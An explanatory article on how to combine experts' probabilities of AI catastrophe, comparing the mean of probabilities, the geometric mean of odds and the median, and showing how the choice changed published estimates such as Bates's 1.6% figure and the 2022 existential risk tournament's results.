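# Averaging expert probabilities of AI catastrophe: the mean of probabilities or the geometric mean of odds

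## How can several experts' probabilities of AI catastrophe be combined into one?

Many people who work on artificial intelligence have estimated the probability that it will end in catastrophe for humanity, informally called p(doom). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that there is no standard method for arriving at this number, and that each estimate reflects one person's views on questions such as how soon advanced AI will come and how hard it will be to control. The estimates vary widely. When 1,321 AI researchers answered a 2023 survey question on the subject, the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70% (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*).

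A pooling rule is a formula that combines several people's probabilities for one event into a single probability. When forecasts are as scattered as these, two ordinary rules can give answers that differ by a factor of nearly four, and published estimates of AI risk have changed depending on which rule was used.

Forecasts are usually pooled because the combined forecast tends to be more accurate than individual ones. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a 2022 tournament on existential risk. On the questions that have since come due, the median forecast was more accurate than individual participants by roughly one standard deviation. No such track record is possible for forecasts of extinction itself. News reports often repeat one person's figure instead. In September 2026, for example, the head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic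 wrote on X that there was a chance above 10% that AI kills all humans within the next decade. Shendruk (2026) objects in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that a number like that sounds scientific but has no data behind it. Pooling doesn't answer this objection, because an average of guesses is still based on guesses, but it does make the result depend less on whose guess reached the headlines.

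### What the experts are giving a probability of

Averaging makes sense only if everyone has answered the same question, and "doom" can mean several things. The narrowest is extinction, which in the 2022 tournament meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive. A "catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the Institute, reports both for the period up to 2100. The median superforecaster (someone with a strong record on short-range questions, mostly about politics and economics) gave 2.13% for an AI catastrophe and 0.38% for extinction by AI. The median AI expert gave 12% and 3%, so the choice of definition changes the figure by a factor of four to six.

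"Existential catastrophe" is broader than extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord uses it for "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential", which could include a world where people survive but never regain control of their future. The 2023 survey question was also broad, asking about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" with no time limit. Another version of the question had a 100-year limit. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey notes that a 5% chance within 100 years is presumably at least 5% for all time.

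Experts' probabilities may also be conditional on different assumptions. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about an AI catastrophe by 2100, again with the 10% threshold, under two assumptions about AI progress up to 2030. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Averaging one expert's "slow" figure with another's "rapid" figure would not give the probability under either assumption.

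In the examples that follow, "catastrophe" means human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment caused by AI before 2100. Five invented experts give it probabilities of 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%.

### Odds and log-odds

The odds of an event are the probability p that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, or p/(1 − p). A forecast of 20% has odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, or 1 to 4. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability again, here 0.25/1.25 = 20%. Small probabilities are nearly equal to their odds (1% has odds of 1 to 99, or about 0.0101). Large probabilities are much lower than their odds, which have no upper limit (99% has odds of 99).

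Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, here the natural logarithm. A forecast of 50% has log-odds of 0, 20% has −1.39, 1% has −4.60 and 99% has +4.60. The scale runs from minus infinity at 0% to plus infinity at 100%.

The log-odds scale is useful mainly because evidence adds up on it. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) gives the example of a disease that affects 0.1% of people and a test that is ten times more likely to come up positive for those who have it than for those who don't. A positive result multiplies a patient's odds by ten, which raises the probability from 0.1% to about 1%. This adds 2.3 to the log-odds, and the same result would add 2.3 from any other starting point.

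### Calibration and the two scores

One way to compare pooling rules is to check the calibration of the forecasts they produce. Forecasts are well calibrated if, for example, about 20 of every 100 events given a 20% probability happen. Calibration alone is a weak test, because someone who knows that a fifth of all questions end in "yes" can pass by answering 20% every time, without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones.

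The Brier score, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) defines it, is (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 20% scores 0.04 if the event fails to happen and 0.64 if it happens. Published Brier scores come in two sizes, which can confuse comparisons. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) explains that the original definition for yes/no questions runs from 0 to 2 and the modern one from 0 to 1. Neyman uses the larger version, which adds up the squared errors for "yes" and for "no", so that the same 20% forecast scores 0.08 or 1.28. (He also puts a minus sign in front, so that higher is better.)

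The log score depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. As a penalty, it is minus the logarithm of that probability. The penalty for the 20% forecast is 0.22 if the event does not happen (−ln 0.8) and 1.61 if it does (−ln 0.2). Many writers leave out the minus sign, in which case a higher score is better.

The Brier and log scores penalize small probabilities very differently. If the event happens, an expert who said 1% gets a Brier score of 0.980, and one who said 0.1% gets 0.998, which is hardly worse. Their log penalties are 4.6 and 6.9. An expert who said 0% gets a Brier score of 1 and an infinite log penalty. Neyman therefore suggests the log score for anyone who cares about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities.

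*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* also warns that when a question set mixes rare and common events, skill at forecasting the rare ones barely affects the average Brier score. A forecaster who always gives the correct base rate b can expect a score of b(1 − b), which is 0.24 for events with a 40% chance but only 0.0099 for events with a 1% chance.

### Four rules on one panel

All four rules below give each expert equal weight, although each has a weighted version.

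| Rule | Formula for n forecasts | Result for the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n | 15.2% |
| Geometric mean of probabilities | (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n) | 3.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | O/(1 + O), where O is the nth root of the product of the n odds | 4.0% |
| Median | the middle forecast when all stand in order of size | 5% |

The mean of probabilities, which the literature calls the linear pool, is the most common of these. The five forecasts add up to 76.1%, so their mean is 15.2%. The expert at 50% contributes 10 of those 15.2 percentage points, which suggests that one forecaster can dominate a pool.

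For the geometric mean of probabilities, multiply instead of adding: 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.00000005. The fifth root of that is 0.0347, or about 3.5%. The median needs no arithmetic, since the third of five forecasts is 5%. (With an even number of forecasts, the usual convention is to go halfway between the middle two.)

The geometric mean of odds takes more steps. First turn each forecast into odds:

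| Forecast | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −6.907 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.595 |
| 5% | 1 to 19 | −2.944 |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | −1.386 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 0 |

The next step is to multiply the odds together. Since 999 × 99 × 19 × 4 × 1 = 7,516,476, the product is 1 to 7,516,476. There are five experts, so the combined odds are the fifth root of this product, or 1 to 23.72. Converting these odds back into a probability gives 1/(1 + 23.72) = 0.0404, or 4.0%.

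The log-odds column gives the same result. Its entries add up to −15.83 and average −3.17, which corresponds to odds of about 0.042 and a probability of 4.0%. Taking the geometric mean of odds is equivalent to averaging log-odds, which is why the rule is called the logarithmic pool.

The panel is invented, but real survey answers can also be lopsided. The 1,321 answers that Kauk reports have a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

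### Two different geometric means

The geometric mean of probabilities gives inconsistent results depending on whether it is applied to the probabilities of doom or of no doom. The same five experts would put the probability of no doom at 99.9%, 99%, 95%, 80% and 50%, and the geometric mean of those is 82.2%. Adding the 3.5% for doom gives 85.7%, although the two should total 100%. An analyst who pools the "no doom" answers and subtracts the result from 100% will therefore report a risk of 17.8%, about five times the figure a colleague gets by pooling the same experts' "doom" answers.

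The other rules don't do this. The mean of probabilities gives 15.2% and 84.8%, the geometric mean of odds gives 4.0% and 96.0%, and the median gives 5% and 95%.

Rescaling the two geometric means so that they sum to 1 fixes this. Dividing 3.47% by their sum, 85.69%, gives 4.04%, the same probability that the geometric mean of odds gives. The two methods agree for any set of forecasts strictly between 0% and 100%. If G is the geometric mean of the probabilities of doom and H is the geometric mean of the probabilities of no doom, the rescaled figure is G/(G + H). Dividing the top and bottom by H gives (G/H)/(1 + G/H). G/H is the nth root of the product of all the p/(1 − p), which is the geometric mean of the odds, and the expression converts it back into a probability.

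For this reason, *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) includes the rescaling in its definition of geometric pooling, as does Neyman. Rescaling also works with more than two outcomes. In Neyman's example, one forecaster gives sun, cloud and rain probabilities of 60%, 36% and 4%, and another gives them 75%, 5% and 20%. Taking the geometric mean for each outcome and then rescaling gives 75%, 15% and 10%.

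Writers often say "geometric mean" without specifying whether they mean of probabilities or of odds. Neyman, for example, first describes logarithmic pooling as taking the geometric mean of forecasts, and the rescaling appears only in the example that follows. On the panel the difference is small, because H is not far below 1: the geometric mean of probabilities is 3.5%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 4.0%. The difference can be much larger. For two experts at 10% and 90%, the two methods give 30% and 50%. A quick way to tell which one a rule uses is to apply it to the opposite event as well. The two results always sum to 1 with the geometric mean of odds, but with the geometric mean of probabilities they sum to less than 1 unless the experts all agree.

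### Where the rules agree and where they part

If every forecast lies between 10% and 90%, the choice between the mean of probabilities and the geometric mean of odds usually matters little. The gap between the two never exceeds about seven percentage points, however many experts there are. For a milder panel of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 60%, the mean of probabilities is 32%, the geometric mean of odds is 29%, the median is 30%, and even the geometric mean of probabilities is 27%.

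Averages on the two scales are close when the probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, because log-odds are a roughly linear function of probability in that range. A rise of ten percentage points adds 0.8 to the log-odds at the edges of the range and 0.4 in the middle. Below 1%, the relationship is no longer close to linear. Going from 1% to 0.1% lowers the probability by less than one percentage point but lowers the log-odds by 2.3, which is more than the drop from 50% to 10%.

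The same stretching happens near 100%. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which pools repeated runs of an AI forecaster, gives an example in which four of five runs give about 95% and the fifth fails and defaults to 50%. The failed run lowers the pooled forecast by about 9 percentage points, to 86%, if the probabilities are averaged, and by about 4, to 91%, if the log-odds are averaged.

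When some forecasts are very small, the two methods can differ by much more than a few points. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives the example of one expert at 0.1% and another at 50%. Their logarithmic pool is about 3%, while the mean of their probabilities is 25%. Many forecasts of AI catastrophe are small, and at least half of the researchers in the 2023 survey answered 5% or less.

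## How much has the choice changed published estimates of AI risk?

The clearest case is Alex Bates's essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022). Bates surveyed 42 people about the steps that could lead to an AI catastrophe and generated thousands of forecasts from their answers. Pooling these forecasts with the geometric mean of odds gave the essay's headline figure of 1.6%. Their mean of probabilities is 9.7%, about six times as high.

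Bates wrote the essay for a contest held by the Future Fund, a grantmaker. The Fund's estimate was 15%, assuming that someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most human work), and it counted a change to below 7% or above 35% as a major update. The mean of 9.7% falls between those thresholds and 1.6% falls well below both, so the choice of average determined whether the survey's result counted as a major update.

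### A chain of six steps

Bates started from a 2021 report in which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke the path to catastrophe into six steps. Carlsmith gave each step a probability, assuming all the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the six to get a probability of catastrophe of about 5% by 2070. He later raised his estimate to about 10%. For the contest, Bates removed the deadline, assumed AGI would be invented, and added a step to exclude cases where people deliberately use AGI to cause a catastrophe.

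The respondents came from Astral Codex Ten, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, three online communities where AI risk is a common topic. Fourteen described themselves as at least marginally expert. The table shows the geometric mean of odds for each question, and the product of the six steps.

| Step, assuming all the steps above it | All respondents | Self-described experts |
|---|---|---|
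| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| AI with the intended goals is much harder to build than AI without them that still looks attractive to use | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI meets inputs that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| The damage grows until roughly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 57.0% | 75.9% |
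| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six steps | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Answer when asked directly for the total | 23.2% | 39.1% |

Before averaging, Bates replaced answers of 0% with 1% and answers of 100% with 99%, because a single 0% would make the average zero and the odds for 100% are infinite. Bates left all other answers unchanged, so an answer of 99.9% counted as a higher probability than an answer of 100%.

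So far the survey points to a risk of around 20%. The 1.6% comes from a further stage, which Bates borrowed from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why humanity has found no alien civilizations. To make one synthetic forecast, take a random respondent's answer to the first step, a random respondent's answer to the second, and so on, then multiply the six. Bates did this 5,000 times. About half of the synthetic forecasts came out below 3%, while about 5% of them came out at 50% or more. That small group alone adds at least 2.5 percentage points to the mean of probabilities, which is more than the entire geometric mean of odds. (Bates thought this spread mattered more than any average of it.)

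### One survey, several answers

There are other ways to pool the same answers. One is to first multiply each respondent's six answers together, which gives one total per person without combining different people's views.

| What goes into the pool | Mean of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to each step, with the six averages then multiplied | 9.7% | 18.7% |
| 5,000 synthetic forecasts | 9.7% | 1.6% |
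| Each respondent's own six answers, multiplied | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Direct answers about the total | – | 23.2% |

The geometric mean of odds is almost twice the mean of probabilities in the first row, but a sixth of it in the second. This is because most answers to the individual steps are high, so answers such as 99% pull the average up on the log-odds scale. Multiplying six answers together gives mostly small results, and the lowest ones pull the average down.

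The mean of probabilities is the same in both rows, apart from small differences due to missing answers. When each step's answer is drawn independently, the mean of the products equals the product of the means, so the 5,000 draws weren't needed for this rule.

The pooled estimate of 1.6% is also sensitive to a few low answers. Dropping the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each step raises it to about 7%. When asked directly for the total probability, almost every respondent gave a figure above 1.6%.

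### The prize and the independence objection

In 2023 Open Philanthropy, another grantmaker, gave the essay a third prize of $25,000 in its own contest, which drew 135 entries. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, wrote that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries and in some cases liked a clear argument for a conclusion they disagreed with. When a reader asked how much the winning entries had changed views at Open Philanthropy, he replied that they had not moved the judges "a ton". The prize is therefore weak evidence that the judges accepted the 1.6% estimate.

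Readers disagreed about what was wrong with the figure. Some objected to the averaging method, using examples about biased coins. In the comments on Schukraft's announcement, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that the headline figure should have been the mean of probabilities, 9.7%. Jaime Sevilla, who favors the geometric mean of odds, thought the main problem was the assumption that the steps are independent, and would have pooled each respondent's total instead. Ted Sanders, another contestant, first objected to the geometric mean but came to agree with Sevilla that assuming independence was the greater error. He regretted that the averaging had taken up so much of the discussion.

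Multiplying conditional probabilities is correct when they all come from one person. Multiplying one person's answer to the first step by another person's answer to the second causes problems, because people who are pessimistic about one step are often pessimistic about others, and mixing answers at random removes that correlation.

Suppose two experts each forecast two steps. One gives each step a 90% probability, for an overall probability of 81%. The other gives each step 10%, for an overall probability of 1%. Mixing their answers freely, so that one expert's answer for the first step can be paired with the other's for the second, adds two forecasts of 9%, which neither expert holds.

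| Forecasts in the pool | Mean of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' own totals: 81%, 1% | 41% | 17% |
| All four combinations: 81%, 9%, 9%, 1% | 25% | 12.5% |

The 25% doesn't account for what we would learn about the experts if the first step happened. If we had trusted them equally before, the expert who gave that step 90% would now be nine times as credible as the one who gave it 10%. Weighting their answers to the second step accordingly gives 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10% = 82%. Multiplying this by the 50% average for the first step gives 41%, the mean of the experts' own totals. Free mixing gives a lower figure because it weights the experts equally at both steps.

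With six steps, the effect on the mean of probabilities is far larger. If the same two experts give 90% and 10% to every step, their own totals average 27%, but the mixed forecasts average less than 2%. The geometric mean of odds changes little in absolute terms, from 0.11% to 0.07%. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the average logarithm of the totals is the same however the answers are combined. The average log-odds behave almost the same way when the probabilities are small.

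The survey shows the same pattern. Keeping each person's answers together raises the mean of probabilities from 9.7% to 17.3%, but raises the geometric mean of odds only from 1.6% to 2.3%. The mean of probabilities is six to eight times the geometric mean of odds. Sevilla and Sanders are right that mixing different people's answers is a fault, but correcting it alone would have left the headline estimate at a similar level. The low estimate came more from the choice of average. Whether that choice was also an error depends on which average is appropriate, and Sevilla and Stein-Perlman disagree about that.

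Sevilla's own proposal, which pools each person's total using the geometric mean of odds, gives 2.3% if the total is the product of that person's six answers and 23.2% if it is their direct answer. Multiplying six answers can produce a total that the respondent might never have stated directly. One person gave four answers below 10%, which puts their product below 0.01%, and two others gave three such answers, which puts theirs below 0.1%. Totals this small greatly lower the geometric mean of odds. In this survey, whether the total came from one question or six affected the result even more than the choice of average.

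### The existential risk tournament

The 2022 tournament on existential risk offers a simpler comparison, because participants directly forecast the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median forecast was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts.

The tournament's data contain 163 forecasts on this question, from superforecasters, AI experts and other participants. The averages below leave out the seven forecasts of exactly zero and use the constant annual risk from 2023 to 2100 implied by each of the others. The last column compounds each average over the 78 years.

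| Pooling rule | Annual risk | Equivalent risk by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of probabilities | 0.120% | 8.9% |
| Median | 0.0129% | 1.0% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.00548% | 0.43% |

The highest annual figure is 22 times the lowest. In terms of the whole period, one rule suggests a chance of about 1 in 11 and another about 1 in 230. (Averaging the totals themselves, rather than the annual risks, would narrow the gap somewhat: the mean would be below 8.9% and the geometric mean of odds above 0.43%.)

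The gap between the averages is this large because the forecasts vary widely. Even excluding zeros, the middle 90% of forecasts range from about one in a million to 37%. The highest forecast, equivalent to a risk of about 92% by 2100, accounts for about a sixth of the mean of annual risks. The highest average is 12 times the lowest for extinction from any cause, and 179 times the lowest for natural causes such as asteroids, where many forecasts are extremely small.

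These factors are large, but the disagreement among the forecasters is much larger. The choice of whose forecasts to include can also change the result considerably. Because the outcomes for 2050 and 2100 were not yet known, the tournament rewarded participants on those questions for predicting what other participants would forecast. Hadshar gives separate medians for the fifth of each group who did this best. For extinction by AI by 2100, the medians were 0.088% among 16 superforecasters and 0.24% among five AI experts, or about a quarter and a twelfth of the medians for their full groups. Five people are very few to base a median on, and there is little evidence that skill at predicting other forecasters carries over to events decades away. Still, the difference between the full group of experts and its best-scoring fifth is larger than the difference between the mean and the median in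 the table.

### Averages of historical comparisons

The same choice arises when the numbers come from history instead of forecasters. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, which won a second prize in Open Philanthropy's contest, estimates the risk from reference classes, meaning sets of past events that resemble the arrival of AGI. One class consists of species that became much more capable than those around them. If AGI is like such a species, the share of other species that died out is a starting estimate of the chance that humans will.

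Freitas-Groff gave more weight to the more informative comparisons and calculated both a weighted mean of the estimates and a weighted geometric mean of their odds. For the geometric mean, Freitas-Groff replaced any estimate of 0% or 100% with the nearest less extreme value.

| Estimate over 50 years | Weighted mean | Weighted geometric mean of odds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of species driven extinct by a newly superior species | 6.69% | 0.524% | 13 |
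| Share of resources taken by a newly superior species | 5.99% | 0.0141% | 425 |
| Extinction risk, all reference classes combined | 3.75% | 0.0322% | 116 |

The second row, which has the widest gap, is a starting estimate of how much of the world's resources AGI might take, not a probability of extinction. For extinction by 2070, the essay's summary gives a mean of "~0.03%-4%", a range running roughly from one average to the other.

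Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of which species to count as comparable. About half of the world's large animal species died out after humans arrived, which gives an estimate of 50%. But chimpanzees and gorillas are also intelligent, and they haven't caused extinctions. Freitas-Groff therefore also divided the 50% by eight, the number of great ape species, and by 450, the number of primate species, which gives 6.25% and 0.11%. With equal weights, the three estimates have a mean of 18.8% and a geometric mean of odds of 4.0%. The geometric mean is low largely because of the 0.11% estimate, which counts every primate as an intelligent species, so someone who finds the comparison with small monkeys far-fetched has reason to doubt the 4.0% figure.

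The exact ratios are also uncertain because some of the essay's averages can't be right as printed. The weighted mean for AI's future share of the economy is 30.5%, but the lowest estimate in that class is 34.3%. For the chance that a current AI system kills everyone, the geometric mean is higher than the highest estimate. Neither is possible if both averages use the same estimates and the weights add up to 100%. Freitas-Groff describes the exercise as rough and invites readers to change the weights.

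### Means and medians in expert surveys

Surveys usually report a median, a mean or both, but rarely a geometric mean of odds. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the mean of 16.2% is more than three times the median of 5%. A journalist could use the same answers to write that "the average researcher" sees a one-in-six chance of catastrophe or that "the typical researcher" sees a one-in-twenty chance.

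Nonresponse bias would also affect the median less than the mean. AI Impacts considers a worst case in which roughly the least worried tenth of participants dropped out or skipped the question. The true median would then be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is still 5%. If all the missing people had answered 0%, the mean would have fallen to about 14.6%.

In February 2026, 59 people who lead or shape work on existential risk estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. They were much more worried than the researchers, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The question covered all causes, not only AI, and the respondents had chosen to work on such risks, so we can't infer much from their answers about AI researchers in general. Their answers are still useful for comparing averages. They were about as spread out as the researchers' answers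 (a standard deviation of 24 percentage points against 23), and the gap between mean and median was also similar (9 points against 11). But because the median was so much higher, the mean was only 1.4 times the median.

The same was true in 2021, when 44 people working on long-term AI risk answered two survey questions about it. The median, the mean and the geometric mean of odds all came out between about 20% and 40% on both questions. The geometric mean of odds was not far below the other two because no one gave a very small forecast. The lowest was 1.9%.

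In some groups the mean and the median are close. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at Harvard University that adapted the question from the 2023 survey and let people choose among ranges. Before the event, the median answer was in the range from 40% to 60% and the mean was 50.5%. High and low answers can balance each other when they center near 50%, but not when the median is 5%, because an answer can then be at most 5 points below the median but up to 95 points above it.

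The two averages are also close when the estimates vary little. Kauk asked 241 AI language models the 2023 question, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged only from 3.5% to 15.8%. The median was 10.0% and the mean 10.2%. Kauk cautions that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments and probably reflect what people have written, including published expert surveys.

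## What does one extreme forecaster do to each average, and why can a single zero erase the rest?

A single forecaster can have a large effect on either average. The mean of probabilities is most affected by a high forecast when the rest are low, and the geometric mean of odds by a forecast very close to 0% or 100%.

### How far one forecast can move the result

With n forecasters, each contributes 1/n of their probability to the mean, so one person can move it by at most 1/n, or 20 percentage points on a panel of five, by going from 0% to 100%. A forecast of p also sets a floor of p/n, whatever the others think. On the panel of 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%, the expert at 50% would keep the mean at 10% even if the other four switched to 0%. The same forecast sets a ceiling of 1 − (1 − p)/n, but this hardly matters for small risks. The expert at 0.1% only keeps the mean from rising above about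 80%.

The geometric mean of odds has no such limits. Neyman writes the weighted version of the rule as

ln(P/(1 − P)) = w₁ ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) + … + wₙ ln(pₙ/(1 − pₙ)),

where P is the pooled probability and the weights w add up to 1. With equal weights, each w is 1/n. If one expert's odds fall by a factor of ten, their log-odds fall by 2.3 and the pooled log-odds fall by 2.3/n, which divides the pooled odds by 10^(1/n). For five experts, 10^(1/5) is about 1.58. The expert can do this again and again, since there is always a smaller number to give, and each further cut divides the pooled odds by another 1.58.

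The geometric mean of probabilities reacts in the same way when a forecast falls, but a rise has a limited effect because a probability can't exceed 100%. In a panel of five, someone at 50% can at most double their probability, which multiplies the result by 2^(1/5), or about 1.15.

The table shows what happens when one member of the panel becomes more extreme.

| Change to the panel | Mean of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds | Geometric mean of probabilities |
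|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2% | 4.0% | 3.5% |
| 0.1% becomes one in a billion | 15.2% | 0.27% | 0.22% |
| 50% becomes 99.9% | 25.2% | 14.4% | 4.0% |
| 50% becomes 99.9999999% | 25.2% | 72.7% | 4.0% |

(The median is 5% in every row.)

If one expert's probability falls from 0.1% to one in a billion, the six tenfold cuts together divide the geometric mean of odds by about 16. The same change lowers the mean of probabilities by only 0.02 percentage points, so someone who reads only that mean would not learn that the expert's estimate had fallen by a factor of a million.

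The third row shows that the geometric mean of probabilities is one-sided. An expert who is now almost certain of catastrophe raises it by only half a percentage point, but raises the other two averages by about ten points. If the analyst pooled the probabilities of "no doom" instead, the skeptics would have almost no influence.

The last row shows that the geometric mean of odds can also favor high estimates. Four of the five experts are at 20% or below, but the pooled figure is 72.7% because the fifth expert's log-odds of +20.7 outweigh the other four, which add up to −15.8. In most data on AI risk, this rule gives a lower figure than the mean of probabilities because the most extreme forecasts are low.

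Smaller changes follow the same pattern. If the most skeptical expert on the original panel goes from 0.1% to 0.2%, the geometric mean of odds rises from 4.0% to 4.6%. The expert at 50% would have to go to 67% to raise it by as much, since both changes double the expert's odds. The first change raises the mean by 0.02 percentage points and the second raises it by 3.3. In general, a small change in a forecast of p affects the geometric mean of odds P(1 − P)/(p(1 − p)) times as much as it affects the mean, where P is the probability given by the geometric mean of odds. This ratio is about 39 for the expert at 0.1% and about 0.16 for the expert at 50%.

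So the geometric mean of odds is reliable only if the panel's smallest numbers are. The difference between 0.1% and 0.2% should have that much influence if the expert has reasons for choosing one figure over the other. If the expert just wanted to write something small, the pooled figure depends heavily on an arbitrary choice.

### Larger panels

A single outlier has less effect on both averages as the panel grows. In the table below, everyone on the panel says 5% except one person. The middle column shows the mean if that person says 99.9%, and the last column shows the geometric mean of odds if they say one in a billion.

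| Size of panel | Mean, with one forecast of 99.9% | Geometric mean of odds, with one forecast of one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24.0% | 0.15% |
| 20 | 9.7% | 2.1% |
| 100 | 5.9% | 4.2% |
| 1,000 | 5.1% | 4.9% |

On a panel of n forecasters, one forecaster acting alone must divide their own odds by 2^n to halve the pooled odds. That divisor is 32 on a panel of five, about 1,000 on a panel of ten, and over four trillion on a panel of 42, the size of Bates's survey.

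Real panels do contain forecasts low enough to noticeably change the geometric mean of odds. In the 2022 tournament, the lowest nonzero forecast of extinction by AI was equivalent to a risk of about one in 100 billion by 2100. Removing it from the 156 nonzero forecasts would raise the geometric mean of the odds of extinction per year by about 14%. Removing the highest forecast would lower the mean of the probabilities by about a sixth, so on this panel the lowest and highest forecasts have similar proportional effects on the averages they influence most.

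Dilution also works only if the outlier is alone. If 5% of forecasters give tiny probabilities, a panel of 1,000 will have about 50 of them, and together they will move the average about as much as one would on a panel of 20.

### Why one zero is enough

A single forecast of exactly 0% makes both the geometric mean of probabilities and the geometric mean of odds zero, however many other forecasters are on the panel. A probability of zero also means odds of zero, and both averages multiply their inputs together, so one zero makes the whole product zero.

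*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calls a single zero's ability to erase the other forecasts the "veto effect". It holds for any member with a weight above zero, so giving a dubious forecaster a weight of 1% doesn't solve the problem. The paper counts the veto as an advantage of the logarithmic pool over the linear pool, because it considers groups whose members may find an outcome unacceptable. That makes sense when a zero means that a member wants to prevent the outcome, but when it means that a member is certain the outcome won't happen, the veto lets that certainty override everyone else's evidence.

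A forecast of 100% has infinite odds, so it sends the geometric mean of odds to 100%. It has a much smaller effect on the geometric mean of probabilities, where it only contributes a factor of 1 instead of a smaller number. If the expert at 50% on the panel switched to 100%, the geometric mean of probabilities would rise from 3.5% to 4.0%, practically the same as if they switched to 99.9%.

If one expert says 0% and another says 100%, the geometric mean of odds is undefined, because it would require multiplying zero by infinity. The mean of probabilities for the same pair is 50%. Pettigrew and Weisberg state in *Geometric Pooling* that, in general, two people's forecasts have a geometric pool only if there is at least one outcome that both consider possible.

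A veto is sometimes correct. In one of Pettigrew and Weisberg's examples, a coin is tossed twice. One person sees only that the first toss was heads, which rules out every sequence that starts with tails. Another sees only that the second toss was tails, which rules out every sequence that ends with heads. Geometric pooling leaves only heads followed by tails, which is what happened. Averaging the two people's probabilities in this example leaves a one-third chance of two heads and a one-third chance of two tails, even though the second person has ruled out two heads and the first has ruled out two tails. But these zeros come from observation, and nobody has observed that AI will not cause human extinction by 2100.

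### Who forecasts zero, and what they may mean by it

Seven of the tournament's 163 forecasts of extinction by AI were exactly zero, and six of those came from superforecasters. Superforecasters also gave all five of the zeros among 157 forecasts of extinction from any cause, and eight of the ten zeros among 161 forecasts of extinction by nuclear war.

They probably used "0%" as shorthand for a very small probability. It is hard to believe that the forecasters meant exactly zero, because new evidence multiplies a person's odds, and zero multiplied by anything is still zero. Someone who really held a probability of 0% could never change their mind, even while the catastrophe was happening. Haste is not a very good explanation either, since *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants had four months of discussion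 and incentives to share their best arguments. Bates also interpreted the survey's answers of 0% and 100% as shorthand, in his case for "almost completely certain".

A survey's response format also affects how many people answer 0%. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) compared an open-ended format with a visual scale from 0% to 100% and a version of that scale that magnified when people clicked on it. Both scales produced fewer answers of exactly 0%, 50% and 100%, especially among people who were less comfortable with numbers. Superforecasters are presumably very comfortable with numbers, so this is only weak evidence that the response format produced some of the tournament's zeros.

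Question format can also greatly change small probabilities that aren't zero. In a 2023 survey by the tournament's organizers, the median answer for human extinction by 2100 was 5% when the question asked for a percentage. When it asked for a "1 in X" chance and gave examples of unlikely events, such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. If a change of format moved one of five experts from 5% to 1 in 15 million, the panel's geometric mean of odds would fall by a factor of about 15, while its mean probability would fall by just under one percentage point.

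### The argument over zeros

In the autumn of 2023, three people argued about the collapse to zero in the comments on Schukraft's announcement of the prize for Bates's essay. Ted Sanders imagined a one-third chance each of living in a world where the probability of doom is 0%, 50% or 100%. The geometric mean of these three numbers is 0%, although the situation is obviously not safe. He then realized that Bates had averaged odds and not probabilities, but thought the objection survived. If even one respondent had said 0%, the whole estimate would have been 0%, which he called "wrong on its face". (His own three worlds are even worse for the geometric mean of odds. Since they include both 0% and 100%, it has no value at all.)

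Zach Stein-Perlman agreed. He thought that the geometric mean fails unless forecasts quickly become rare toward 0% and 100%, and saw this as a reason to think it the wrong statistic. That condition is stricter than necessary. If forecasts are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, many are near the ends, but their average log-odds is 0 and the pooled probability is a sensible 50%. The problem comes from forecasts at exactly 0% or 100%, or from a few that are extraordinarily close.

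Bates had already changed every 0% to 1%, so the collapse to zero does not occur in the essay. It is still a fair criticism of the geometric mean of odds, which needed that change to give an answer.

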